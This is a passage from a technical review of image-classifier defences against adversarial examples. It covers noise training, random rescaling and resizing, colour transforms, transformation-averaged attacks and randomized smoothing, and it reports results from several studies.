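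In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) injected correlated noise into a network's later layers and used Gaussian noise on the input as a baseline. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.45 performed about as well as the correlated noise under weak and moderate attacks. Under strong attacks, correlated noise in the second convolutional layer did better. The study does not isolate the effect of noise in training.

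### Two-class networks and uniform noise

The most pessimistic results come from Sutton and colleagues, who trained a separate network for each of nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They added uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise, drawing fresh noise each time an image appeared in training. Their simple white-box attack computed the gradient of the loss once, tried 256 step sizes in that direction up to an L2 distance of 5, and recorded the smallest step that changed the prediction.

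The table shows their test results averaged over the nine pairs. The attack success rate includes only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy and the success rate determine robust accuracy for each pair.

| Noise range | Equivalent σ | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy | Mean size of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 9.4% | 0.91 |
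| ±0.1 | 0.06 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 5.4% | 0.51 |
| ±0.5 | 0.29 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 6.0% | 0.82 |
| ±1 | 0.58 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 7.8% | 1.01 |

Robust accuracy was lower at every noise level than without noise. Sutton and colleagues conclude that noise has little effect on susceptibility to attack, and that strong noise greatly reduces accuracy. They also observe that the average successful attack gets larger as the noise gets stronger. This is true among the networks trained with noise, but only those trained with the strongest noise took larger attacks to fool, on average, than the undefended networks.

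Sutton and colleagues warn that even the increase at higher noise levels may be partly an artefact. Images close to the decision boundary are the easiest to attack, and a less accurate network is also most likely to misclassify them before any attack. Those misclassified images drop out of the average, so it rises even if the boundary around the remaining images hasn't moved.

This effect can't explain why the weakest noise nearly halved the size of successful attacks, because clean accuracy fell by only one point. The decision boundary may have moved closer to the images. Or the noise may have made the gradient point more directly toward the nearest error, so the attack found errors it had missed in the undefended networks. A search in many directions could distinguish the two explanations, but this attack searches in only one.

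The averages also hide large differences between the pairs. For ships and trucks, the strongest noise cut the attack success rate from 78.0% to 61.9%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 74.6%. For cars and birds, the same noise raised the success rate from 86.1% to 98.8% and halved the average size of successful attacks. Some of this variation may come from chance in training, because there was only one network for each pair and noise level.

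The uniform distribution probably did not cause the poor results. Sutton and colleagues repeated the experiment with noise drawn uniformly from a ball in the 3,072-dimensional input space. In so many dimensions, each coordinate of this noise is almost normally distributed, so the noise is very close to Gaussian. The results were nearly the same. Successful attacks averaged 0.51 with the weakest ball noise and 0.99 with the strongest.

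### When more noise makes a network worse

In *Training Image Derivatives*, Avrutskiy (2023) tested a wide range of noise levels on a regression task. His networks estimated the positions of three corners of a cube from a 41-by-41-pixel picture. For a slightly altered picture, he defined the correct answer as the cube whose image is closest to it. Because he could calculate how this answer changes with the picture, he could measure two kinds of vulnerability separately.

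A sensitivity attack changes the network's output without changing the right answer, while an invariance attack alters the image so that the right answer changes but the output does not. Noise training rewards a network for giving the same output on an image and its noisy copies, which should reduce sensitivity but can also teach the network to ignore changes that alter the right answer.

Avrutskiy trained a network with four million weights at values of σ from 0.005 to 0.17. Vulnerability to sensitivity attacks fell steadily as the noise increased, but invariance attacks became more effective from about σ = 0.1. Overall vulnerability was lowest at σ = 0.095 and then began to rise. The error on clean images rose throughout, reaching 2.47% at σ = 0.055, compared with 0.43% for ordinary training.

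Using a larger network reduced vulnerability mainly on the training images. At σ = 0.055, tripling the number of weights to 12 million lowered vulnerability to sensitivity attacks from 16.5% to 12.6% on training images, but only from 17.0% to 15.6% on test images. These percentages measure how fast the relative error grows with the size of the perturbation. Avrutskiy attributes the difference to the larger network learning small regions of constant output around individual training images. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained classifiers showed a similar gap between training and test images.

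He calculates the worst direction for a very small perturbation from the gradients, so his measurements don't depend on whether a search succeeds. They don't cover larger perturbations, and the best σ for cube pictures may not be the best for photographs. Still, they raise a problem that ordinary robustness tests don't measure. Those tests treat every input within the permitted distance as having the same correct class, so they count sensitivity errors but not invariance errors.

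### The cost in clean accuracy

The reported loss of accuracy on clean images ranges from almost nothing for AlexNet on MNIST to more than nine points for the two-class CIFAR-10 networks. Zantedeschi and colleagues say their method did not hurt performance on clean images. The loss depends on the strength of the noise, the share of training images that receive it, and the task, since a digit remains readable under noise that hides the details of a small photograph.

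In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, varying the noise level (σ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5) and the share of training images with noise, from none to all. They repeated each setting ten times. Accuracy on clean images stayed fairly stable at σ = 0.1 whatever the share of noisy images, but at the two higher levels it declined as the share grew.

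Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that accuracy on noisy test images rose substantially when only 5% of the training images were noisy, and changed little when the share increased beyond about 10%. They tested random corruption but no attacks, so it remains unclear whether such a small share would also be enough to improve accuracy under attack.

Their results help explain why training with noise did different amounts of harm in the other experiments. Wang and colleagues left three-quarters of each training set clean, while Sutton and colleagues added noise to every image and used a σ as high as 0.58. At that level, a colour value typically changes by more than half the range from black to full brightness.

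### Why the attack results disagree

Noise training can do little about a boundary many σ away, because noisy copies almost never cross it. An attacker can go much further. If every one of $n$ input values may change by ε, the attack can cover an L2 distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, and its length in units of the training noise is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

The table applies this measure to the classifiers above. For attacks with an L2 limit, the length is that limit divided by σ.

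| Study and data | σ | Attack | Robust accuracy, without and with noise | Clean accuracy, without and with noise | Maximum length of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zantedeschi and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | White-box FGSM, increasing steps | 52.07%, 73.96% | No loss reported | No fixed limit |
| Zantedeschi and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | Transferred FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 94.46%, 98.47% | No loss reported | 9σ |
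| Zantedeschi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | Transferred FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 51.55%, 59.96% | No loss reported | 111σ |
| Wang and colleagues, MNIST, AlexNet | Up to 0.43 | FGSM, 24 sizes up to L2 = 12 | Below 40% with noise | Near 100% with noise | 28σ at the strongest noise |
| Cheng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | White-box PGD, 100 steps, ε = 0.03 | 0.1%, 9.46% | 93.34% without noise | 17σ |
| Sutton and colleagues, CIFAR-10 pairs | 0.06 | White-box, one direction, L2 up to 5 | 9.4%, 5.4% | 93.3%, 92.3% | 87σ |
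| Sutton and colleagues, CIFAR-10 pairs | 0.58 | White-box, one direction, L2 up to 5 | 9.4%, 7.8% | 93.3%, 84.1% | 9σ |

The results of the two CIFAR-10 experiments with σ close to 0.05 conflict most clearly. Robust accuracy rose by 8.4 points in one and fell by 4 in the other. The experiments differed in their networks and tasks, and also in what the attacker knew. Sutton and colleagues followed the noise-trained network's own gradient, while Zantedeschi and colleagues used images that exploited the weaknesses of another network. Much of the perturbation in those images probably pointed in directions that had little effect on the noise-trained network, making it more like the random noise that the network had learned to tolerate.

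The length of an attack therefore limits how far it can move an image towards a boundary, but a poorly aimed attack may move it only a small part of that distance. This is how one network could classify 59.96% of images correctly under a transferred attack of up to 111σ, while another classified only 9.46% correctly under a white-box attack of 17σ. One-step attacks are also less well aimed than PGD, which can adjust its direction as it approaches the boundary.

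Sutton and colleagues' averages also fit this account. With the weakest noise, successful attacks moved images about 9σ on average. Training noise would almost never cross a flat boundary that far away, so moving the boundary outwards would barely reduce the loss. With the strongest noise, the average was only about 1.75σ. About 4% of noisy copies would cross a flat boundary at that distance, which adds to the loss, but a network trained on such noisy images also has trouble telling the classes apart.

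The results also depend on the norm and the number of input values. With σ = 0.1 and an L-infinity limit of 0.03, an attacker can move an MNIST digit about 8σ in L2 distance, a CIFAR-10 image 17σ and a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image 116σ. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, the attacker can move an image 5σ, regardless of its size. A given σ may therefore seem effective on small images or under a tight L2 limit, and nearly useless against an L-infinity attack on large images. These distances assume that every pixel contributes equally to the attack, so they are upper limits.

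Studies can also disagree because they measure robustness differently. Suppose noise training doubles the smallest successful perturbation for every image, from an L2 distance of 0.4 to 0.8. A paper that reports the average smallest perturbation would show a twofold gain in robustness. If attacks were limited to a distance of 0.5, their success rate would drop from 100% to zero. Under the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, which allows L2 distances up to about 1.7, the success rate could stay at 100%.

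Zantedeschi and colleagues' MNIST results contain a milder example. They compared training on noise with virtual adversarial training, which perturbs each training image in the direction that most changes the network's output. Accuracy under the FGSM search was almost equal, at 73.96% with noise and 73.32% with virtual adversarial training. However, fooling the noise-trained network took an average relative change of 0.440, compared with 0.308 for the other network.

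## Random rescaling of the data

Random rescaling, like adding noise, takes little computation. The term can refer to two operations. Intensity scaling multiplies every pixel value by the same random factor, which makes the picture brighter or darker. Random resizing changes the number of pixels, which makes the objects larger or smaller. Developers can apply either one only in training, so that the attacker faces a fixed network, or at prediction time, drawing a new factor or size for every input. Most published attacks on rescaling target random resizing at prediction time, so their results are weak evidence about training on rescaled data.

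### Intensity scaling in a network without biases

A bias is a constant that a unit adds to the weighted sum of its inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number $a$ multiplies every logit by $a$:

$$z(ax) = a\,z(x)$$

For $a>0$, a linear layer without biases turns $ah$ into $aWh$, and a ReLU turns $au$ into $a\max(0,u)$. Average and max pooling also preserve the factor, so scaling the input by $a$ scales the logits by $a$. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class stays the same, but the confidence changes exactly as it would if the logits were divided by a temperature of $1/a$.

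The distance to the decision boundary grows in proportion to $a$. If adding $\delta$ to $x$ makes two logits equal, adding $a\delta$ to $ax$ does too, because $z(ax+a\delta) = a\,z(x+\delta)$. The table shows an invented two-class example in which the original image is 0.2 from the boundary.

| Factor $a$ | Logits | Confidence | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.622 | 0.1 |
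| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.731 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0.881 | 0.4 |
| 5 | (5, 0) | 0.993 | 1.0 |

Under an L2 limit of 0.3, an attacker could fool this network on the two darker images but not on the two brighter ones. A defender can't make the network harder to fool by brightening images inside the classifier, because the attacker has already added $\delta$ by then. The network receives $a(x+\delta)$ and gives it the same class as $x+\delta$. Random intensity scaling at prediction time therefore doesn't change the predictions of a network without biases, on either clean or attacked images.

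Scaled copies do almost as little in training. With two classes and a lead $m(x)$ for the correct one, the average loss over random factors is

$$\mathbb{E}_a \log\left(1+e^{-a\,m(x)}\right)$$

The network affects this loss only through $m(x)$, its lead on the original image, which ordinary training is already designed to increase. A network that classifies the original correctly also classifies every scaled copy correctly, wherever its boundary lies in other directions. The copies therefore add no constraint on which perturbations cross the boundary. They change how much weight each example has in training, so the trained network won't be exactly the same as one trained without them.

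The rescaled copies also don't stop the logits from growing. Suppose the factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability and the correct class's logit leads by 4 on the original image. The average loss is 0.065, compared with 0.018 for the original image alone, and it falls about 1.8 times as fast as the original's loss when the lead grows. The darker copies keep the loss from levelling off as early, so training pushes the logits up slightly more strongly.

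### What biases and normalisation change

Most real networks have biases, and multiplying the input by $a$ then has a second effect. If $b$ stands for all the biases in the network,

$$z(ax;\,b) = a\,z(x;\,b/a)$$

The network therefore gives a brighter image the class it would give the original if its biases were smaller. As $a$ grows, the biases stop mattering, which is why the ReLU theorem also holds for networks with biases.

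Scaled copies can conflict with the original labels. The one-input network described earlier, which had a bias of −2 in one unit, put the input 4 in class B and the input 2 in class A. Halving the intensity of 4 but keeping its label would produce an input of 2 labelled B, although 2 belongs to A. Training on such copies would push the network to ignore intensity, which is all that separates the classes in this example. Photographs contain much more information, so the same training would usually do less damage.

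Even if a network has biases, rescaling tests its response in only one direction per image. The copy $ax$ differs from $x$ by $(a-1)x$, so it lies on the line through the original and an all-black image. An attack can move the image in any direction, and even Gaussian noise moves it slightly in all of them.

Normalisation changes the calculation again. A common method subtracts the dataset's mean pixel value $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $s$. The scaled image then becomes

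$$\frac{ax-\mu}{s} = a\,\frac{x-\mu}{s} + \frac{(a-1)\mu}{s}$$

The last term shifts every input value, so the logits no longer grow in exact proportion even if the network has no biases. Some systems instead normalise each image by its own mean and standard deviation, which cancels the factor. The network then receives the same input for the scaled copy as for the original, so its confidence is the same and training on the copy is no different from training on the original. Clipping complicates both cases, because when pixel values are limited to 1, a factor of 1.5 turns everything above 0.67 white and destroys detail.

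### Why a perturbation weakens at another size

The usual resizing methods make each pixel of the new image a weighted average of nearby pixels in the old one. When an image grows from 330 to 331 pixels across, the new pixels near the middle fall halfway between two old ones and take the average of both. A perturbation that alternates between +8 and −8 from one pixel to the next cancels out there but survives near the edges. A photograph changes little, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

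Resizing also changes the network's internal signals, because its filters cover a fixed number of pixels while the object changes size. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) measured the combined effect on DeepLab v2, a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph. DeepLab v2 processes each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel.

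They scored predictions by intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. The table gives the score under attack as a percentage of the score on clean images. The attack took ten small FGSM steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, with a limit of 8/255 on the total change to any pixel value.

| Size at which the network processed the image | Attack built at 50% | Attack built at 75% | Attack built at 100% | Attack built at all three sizes |
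|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 20.0% |
| 75% | 99.5% | 17.9% | 89.9% | 20.4% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 79.0% | 15.5% | 16.8% |

An attack built at one image size did severe damage at that size and little at the others. An attack built at all three sizes did nearly as much damage at each size as an attack built for that size alone. A single image can evidently hold perturbations for different sizes with little interference between them.

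Combining the three sizes in one network helped only slightly. Under the all-sizes attack, the combined network kept 21.5% of its clean score, while the single-size networks kept 15.5% to 18.0% under attacks made for them. The gap was wider under one-step FGSM, where the combined network kept 53.1% and the single-size networks kept 37.3% to 39.7%. Testing with only this weaker attack would have made the combined network look much safer.

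The protection also depends on the attacker not knowing the size. Because resizing takes weighted averages, it amounts to multiplying the image by a fixed matrix $R_s$ for each size $s$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the original image is then

$$\nabla_x L\bigl(f(R_s x),\,y\bigr) = R_s^{\top} g$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the resized image. An attacker who knows $s$ can treat the resizing as one more layer of the network and run any standard attack through it. A defence based on resizing therefore has to choose the size at random after the attacker has committed to a perturbation.

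### Random resizing and padding at prediction time

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) describe such a defence for ImageNet networks in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. It resizes each image from 299 pixels across to a random size between 299 and 330, then places it at a random position in a black frame 331 pixels across. This allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The defence needs no retraining and almost no extra computation.

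They tested the defence on 5,000 images that all their networks classified correctly, so accuracy was 100% without the defence or an attack. The random layers reduced this to between 97.3% and 99.3%. Three kinds of attacker built adversarial images. The first did not know about the random layers. The second knew about them and attacked through a single fixed pattern, with the image at its original size in the centre of the frame. The third attacked 21 patterns at once, covering five sizes and up to five positions for each. The table gives accuracy for Inception-v3, an ordinarily trained network, with FGSM limits on a scale of 0 to 255.

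| Attack | No defence | Defence unknown to attacker | Attacker uses one pattern | Attacker uses 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

Knowing that the defence existed helped the attacker a great deal with 21 patterns, but almost not at all with one. With 21 patterns, the defended network was no more accurate against FGSM at ε = 10 than the undefended one had been. The 21-pattern tests used only 500 of the images because they required so much computation, but the drops in accuracy are too large to be due to chance.

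DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner make the defence look better than it is. They search for the smallest change that succeeds, so they tend to leave the image just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can move it back. Enlarging images by one pixel, from 330 to 331, raised Inception-v3's accuracy to 99.4% under DeepFool and 97.8% under Carlini-Wagner. FGSM always makes the largest change it is allowed, and at ε = 10 the same enlargement raised accuracy only from 36.4% to 51.0%. Xie and colleagues did not test PGD.

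The defence did best on a network with adversarial training, where accuracy under the 21-pattern attacks was at least 86.1%. Xie and colleagues entered this combination in a 2017 defence competition. It scored 0.924 across 156 attacks and came second of 107 entries, while the same adversarial training without random layers scored 0.773 and came 56th. However, *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) points out that the evaluation did not include adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the transformations.

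A wider range of sizes would force the attacker to account for more possibilities, but it would also lower accuracy on clean images. Xie and colleagues kept the range narrow because larger changes in size cause a significant drop in accuracy. In *Impact of Scaled Image on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu and Shi (2022) show that ordinary networks are sensitive to size even without an attacker. They cut up to 60 pixels from the width and height of ImageNet photographs and enlarged the rest to the original size. The accuracy of VGG19, a convolutional network, fell from 82.5% to 69.5%, and that of AlexNet from 71.6% to 58.6%. Some of this loss comes from the missing edges of the pictures rather than the change in size.

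### Random brightness, contrast and colour

Xie and colleagues also tried four random colour adjustments at prediction time. The contrast adjustment, with a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, is the most similar to intensity scaling. The brightness adjustment shifts pixel values by up to 32/255. The table gives Inception-v3's accuracy when the attacker did not know about the adjustment.

| Random adjustment | No attack | FGSM, ε = 2 | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
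|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Brightness | 99.6% | 34.9% | 79.4% | 34.5% |
| Saturation | 99.6% | 34.2% | 82.6% | 39.2% |
| Contrast | 99.5% | 37.0% | 90.4% | 56.8% |
| Hue | 99.4% | 38.1% | 95.0% | 72.1% |
| Resizing and padding | 97.3% | 65.1% | 98.3% | 96.9% |

All four colour adjustments reduced clean accuracy less than resizing did, but they also protected the network less. They raised accuracy under FGSM by at most five points. They helped more against the two attacks that stop close to the decision boundary, where a slight change in the logits can restore the right answer.

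Pure intensity scaling would not have corrected the classification of any adversarial image in a network without biases. Random contrast adjustment corrected many, possibly because it usually stretches pixel values around their average instead of multiplying them all by the same factor. Clipping and the network's biases may also have contributed, since they break the exact proportionality between pixel values and the network's outputs. Adding any one of the colour adjustments to random resizing and padding improved results only slightly, and Xie and colleagues did not test the colour adjustments against attackers who knew about them.

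The same experiment also provides some evidence about training, because the standard training procedure for these networks already included all four adjustments, over the same ranges. The three ordinarily trained networks still had at most 0.3% accuracy under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner when no defence was used at prediction time. Training on random brightness and contrast was therefore not enough to stop either attack, though it's impossible to tell whether it helped without a comparison network.

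### Attacks averaged over random transformations

Xie and colleagues argued that an attacker could not realistically defeat all 12,528 patterns at once. But an attacker doesn't have to. It is enough to find one perturbation that works for most random draws, by maximising the average loss:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\; L\bigl(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y\bigr)$$

Here $t$ is a random transformation, such as a size and position. At each step, the attacker draws a few transformations, computes the gradient through each, and follows the average. Athalye and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 as expectation over transformation. Drawing new transformations at every step also helps avoid overfitting to a fixed set, which was a weakness of the 21-pattern attack. The Carlini-Wagner images in that test cut accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 patterns used to build them, but only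 to 62.9% on random ones.

A simplified example shows when an attack can succeed by averaging over random image sizes. Suppose the correct class's logit leads by 4 at each of two sizes. A perturbation made for one size lowers the lead by 10 at that size and by 2 at the other, so it succeeds on only half the random draws. If the logits respond linearly, an equal mixture of the two perturbations lowers the lead by 6 at both sizes and always succeeds. With ten sizes that have equally little in common, an equal mixture of ten perturbations would lower each lead by only 2.8 and always fail. Random transformations can offer some real protection if they differ enough from one another, but neighbouring image sizes probably have a lot in common.

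Arnab and colleagues predicted that attacks built at several image sizes would defeat random resizing, and noted that two other papers had already confirmed this. They also tested random JPEG compression, blurring, colour changes and conversion to greyscale, all of which substantially protected DeepLab v2 against an attack that ignored them. When they averaged the attack's gradient over ten random draws of the transformation, compression and blurring gave only marginal protection, and colour changes and greyscale conversion gave none.

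The attacker needs to know which kind of transformation to expect. Perturbations designed to survive compression or blurring often failed against the colour transformations, although those designed to survive greyscale conversion worked better across all the transformations. A defender could try to keep the transformation secret, but Arnab and colleagues object that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. In random resizing, the key is the size drawn for each image, and an attack that averages over the possible sizes works without it.

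### Defences with many transformations

Sitawarin and colleagues tested whether a much larger variety of transformations would give a stronger defence. Their defence draws from 33 types, including noise, blurring, colour changes, compression and five geometric transformations. It applies a random selection to several copies of the image and averages the network's probabilities over the copies. They tuned the strength of each transformation to make the defence as robust as possible, then tested it on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and on Imagenette, ten classes of ImageNet photographs, with ε = 16/255.

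| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with averaging | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Standard averaged attack | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Improved averaged attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, the standard averaged attack left most of the apparent protection in place, and the improved attack removed nearly all of it. The gradient from each random draw pointed in a somewhat different direction, so averaging over a few draws estimated the gradient poorly. The improved attack averaged the logits before computing the loss, replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the top wrong logit and the correct one, and gave more weight to gradients that varied less between draws. It also combined gradients from many earlier steps. This last change alone reduced accuracy to 23%, while the other changes without it reduced accuracy to 51%. Even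 the full attack needed over a thousand steps before its success levelled off.

AutoAttack, the strongest of the standard attacks on ordinary networks, was the weakest here. It usually stops at the classifier's first mistake, which is reasonable if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. But a random classifier may make that mistake by chance and give the right class on the next draw.

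On CIFAR-10, the defence kept 29.9% accuracy under the improved attack, while an ordinary network fell to 0%. On clean images, however, the defence was 14 points less accurate than the ordinary network. Adversarial training did better on both measures, with 81.9% accuracy on clean images and 45.3% under attack. Because the defence mixes 33 transformations, these figures do not show how much random resizing contributes.

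An attacker can also fail by approximating the transformations badly. Sitawarin and colleagues re-created an earlier defence, Barrage of Random Transforms, whose designers had tested it using small neural networks to imitate each transformation. Each output pixel of these networks could depend only on input pixels within about 11 pixels of it, so the networks could not reproduce a crop that moves part of a 224-pixel image much further. When Sitawarin and colleagues used exact gradients wherever they existed, the defence's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 25.2%. Interpolated resizing has an exact gradient, so an attacker does not need to approximate it.

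Averaging over image sizes helps an attacker even without access to the defended model. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, built adversarial images on four ordinary networks, averaging each gradient over seven versions of the image at different resolutions. With ε = 16/255, the images got past the resizing-and-padding defence 25% to 50% of the time, depending on the network used to build them. An attack that randomly resized and padded a single version at each step succeeded 8% to 22% of the time. These are transfer attacks, so their success rates are only a lower bound on what an attacker with full access could achieve.

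### Rescaling in training only

If images are randomly rescaled only during training, the attacker faces a fixed network at a known image size and has no randomness to average over. Any protection has to come from what the network learned. Training with random rescaling teaches it to recognise objects at different sizes, which is different from resisting a small change chosen to cause the most error.

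Random resizing, unlike Gaussian noise, can improve clean accuracy. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos studied random resized crops in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021). This standard step in ImageNet training cuts out a random part of the picture and resizes it to a fixed size. Because it changes both the size and the position of the object, they trained 18-layer residual networks with each change separately.

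| Change in training | Clean ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Size only, with random-size crops from the centre | 67.8% |
| Position only, with random shifts of up to 30% | 69.1% |
| Both, with random resized crops | 70.1% |

Varying only the size raised accuracy by more than four points, though varying the position raised it more. Standard augmentation, which also included horizontal flips, made the network's internal signals barely more stable when the image was enlarged. Bouchacourt and colleagues did not attack any of these networks.

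Experiments that test networks against attacks have used other kinds of augmentation. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a random mix of flips, rotations, colour changes and padded crops. A padded crop adds a border and cuts out a window of the original size, so it shifts the picture without resizing it. The colour changes included a random brightness factor between 0.75 and 1.25, a form of intensity scaling that the researchers did not test separately.

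Networks trained with this mix were considerably more robust to 100 steps of PGD with a limit of 1/255 than networks trained without augmentation. At the usual limit of 8/255, the attack caused errors on more than 99% of images for every network, with or without augmentation. Ordinary augmentation seems to move the decision boundary slightly farther from the images, but not nearly far enough to resist an attack of the usual size. The same study found that several newer methods, such as mixup, often made networks easier to attack unless combined with ordinary augmentation.

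Augmentation has a much larger effect when developers combine it with adversarial training. In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. They varied only the augmentation and tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. The last column, calculated from the other two, covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

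| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 22.0% | 67% |
| Horizontal flips | 72.3% | 28.7% | 60% |
| Flips and padded crops | 74.1% | 34.4% | 54% |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together, so the lower attack success rate is not explained by the network misclassifying vulnerable images before the attack. One likely reason for the improvement is that the network sees more varied images and has less chance to memorise the adversarial examples it trains on. However, flips and padded crops do not change an object's size, so the result does not show that random resizing would help in the same way. In a similar experiment without adversarial training or augmentation, robust accuracy was 0%.

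The choice of augmentation can also reverse the apparent effect of another defence. Kozyra and Reinert's penalty on sharp changes in the network's output raised robust accuracy by 7.4 points when they trained without augmentation, but lowered it by 8.7 points when they trained with flips and padded crops. A test of random rescaling would therefore need to include the augmentation developers normally use.

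The evidence about random resizing in training is indirect, because none of these studies trained matching networks with and without it and then ran a strong white-box attack on both. That evidence gives little reason to expect much protection from resizing alone. Random resized crops have long been common in ImageNet training, yet ordinary ImageNet networks remain easy to attack, as Rossolini's tests showed. Resizing may still help a little, especially when combined with adversarial training, where flips and padded crops added more than 12 points of robust accuracy.

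## What noise at prediction time and adversarial training add, and their cost

Adding noise to training data or rescaling it takes little extra compute, but neither protects much against a strong white-box attack. Randomized smoothing and adversarial training protect better but take more compute. Randomized smoothing adds noise during both training and prediction, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions for many noisy copies of the input, which gives a provable guarantee. Adversarial training uses the worst perturbations an attack can find instead of random noise.

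### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$, the base classifier. They make many copies of the input, add fresh Gaussian noise to each, and answer with the class that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\bigl(f(x+\delta)=c\bigr), \qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

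Suppose $f$ gives the top class to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share $p_B$. Their theorem states that the vote $g$ keeps the same answer under every perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Bigr)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, as before. The runner-up's share is at most $1-p_A$, so the safe radius is at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With σ = 0.25 and $p_A = 0.99$, it is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

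The theorem holds because a small shift in the input changes the vote only gradually. Adding a perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues work out which base classifier would lose votes fastest. It has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation, and its share of votes for the top class after a shift of length $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is

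$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Bigr)$$

Every other base classifier with the same $p_A$ keeps at least this share. The table shows the worst case for σ = 0.25 and $p_A = 0.99$.

| Length of the perturbation | Smallest possible share for the top class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |

The top class always wins the vote if its share is above one half. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how far a single network's boundary lies from an image, but their estimate depended on real boundaries being roughly flat. For the vote, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the radius holds for boundaries of any shape. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger radius, because for any longer perturbation some base classifier with the same shares would change its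 answer.

### Why the guarantee belongs to the vote

The theorem holds for any base classifier $f$, but its guarantee covers only the vote over noisy copies, not $f$'s own answers. Suppose $f$ makes errors in a thin region 0.05 from an image, and only 0.5% of the noisy copies fall there. An attacker can fool $f$ with a perturbation of 0.05. The correct class still gets 99.5% of the vote, so at σ = 0.25 the vote's safe radius is 0.64. A developer who trains on noise but uses the network without the vote doesn't get this guarantee.

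Voting also can't improve a two-class linear classifier. Cohen and colleagues show that the vote always agrees with such a classifier, and that the certified radius is exactly the input's distance from the decision boundary. Voting can protect a deep network because some of the network's errors lie in small, irregular regions that few noisy copies of the input reach.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so the procedure classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Even when every copy gets the same class, the bound with $n$ copies is only $0.001^{1/n}$, which limits the radius.

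| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Certifying one image with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, the ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image, classified 65% correctly and abstained on 12%. An attacker can exploit the abstentions, because a perturbation slightly shorter than the safe radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and the system then often abstains.

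### Why random sampling works here

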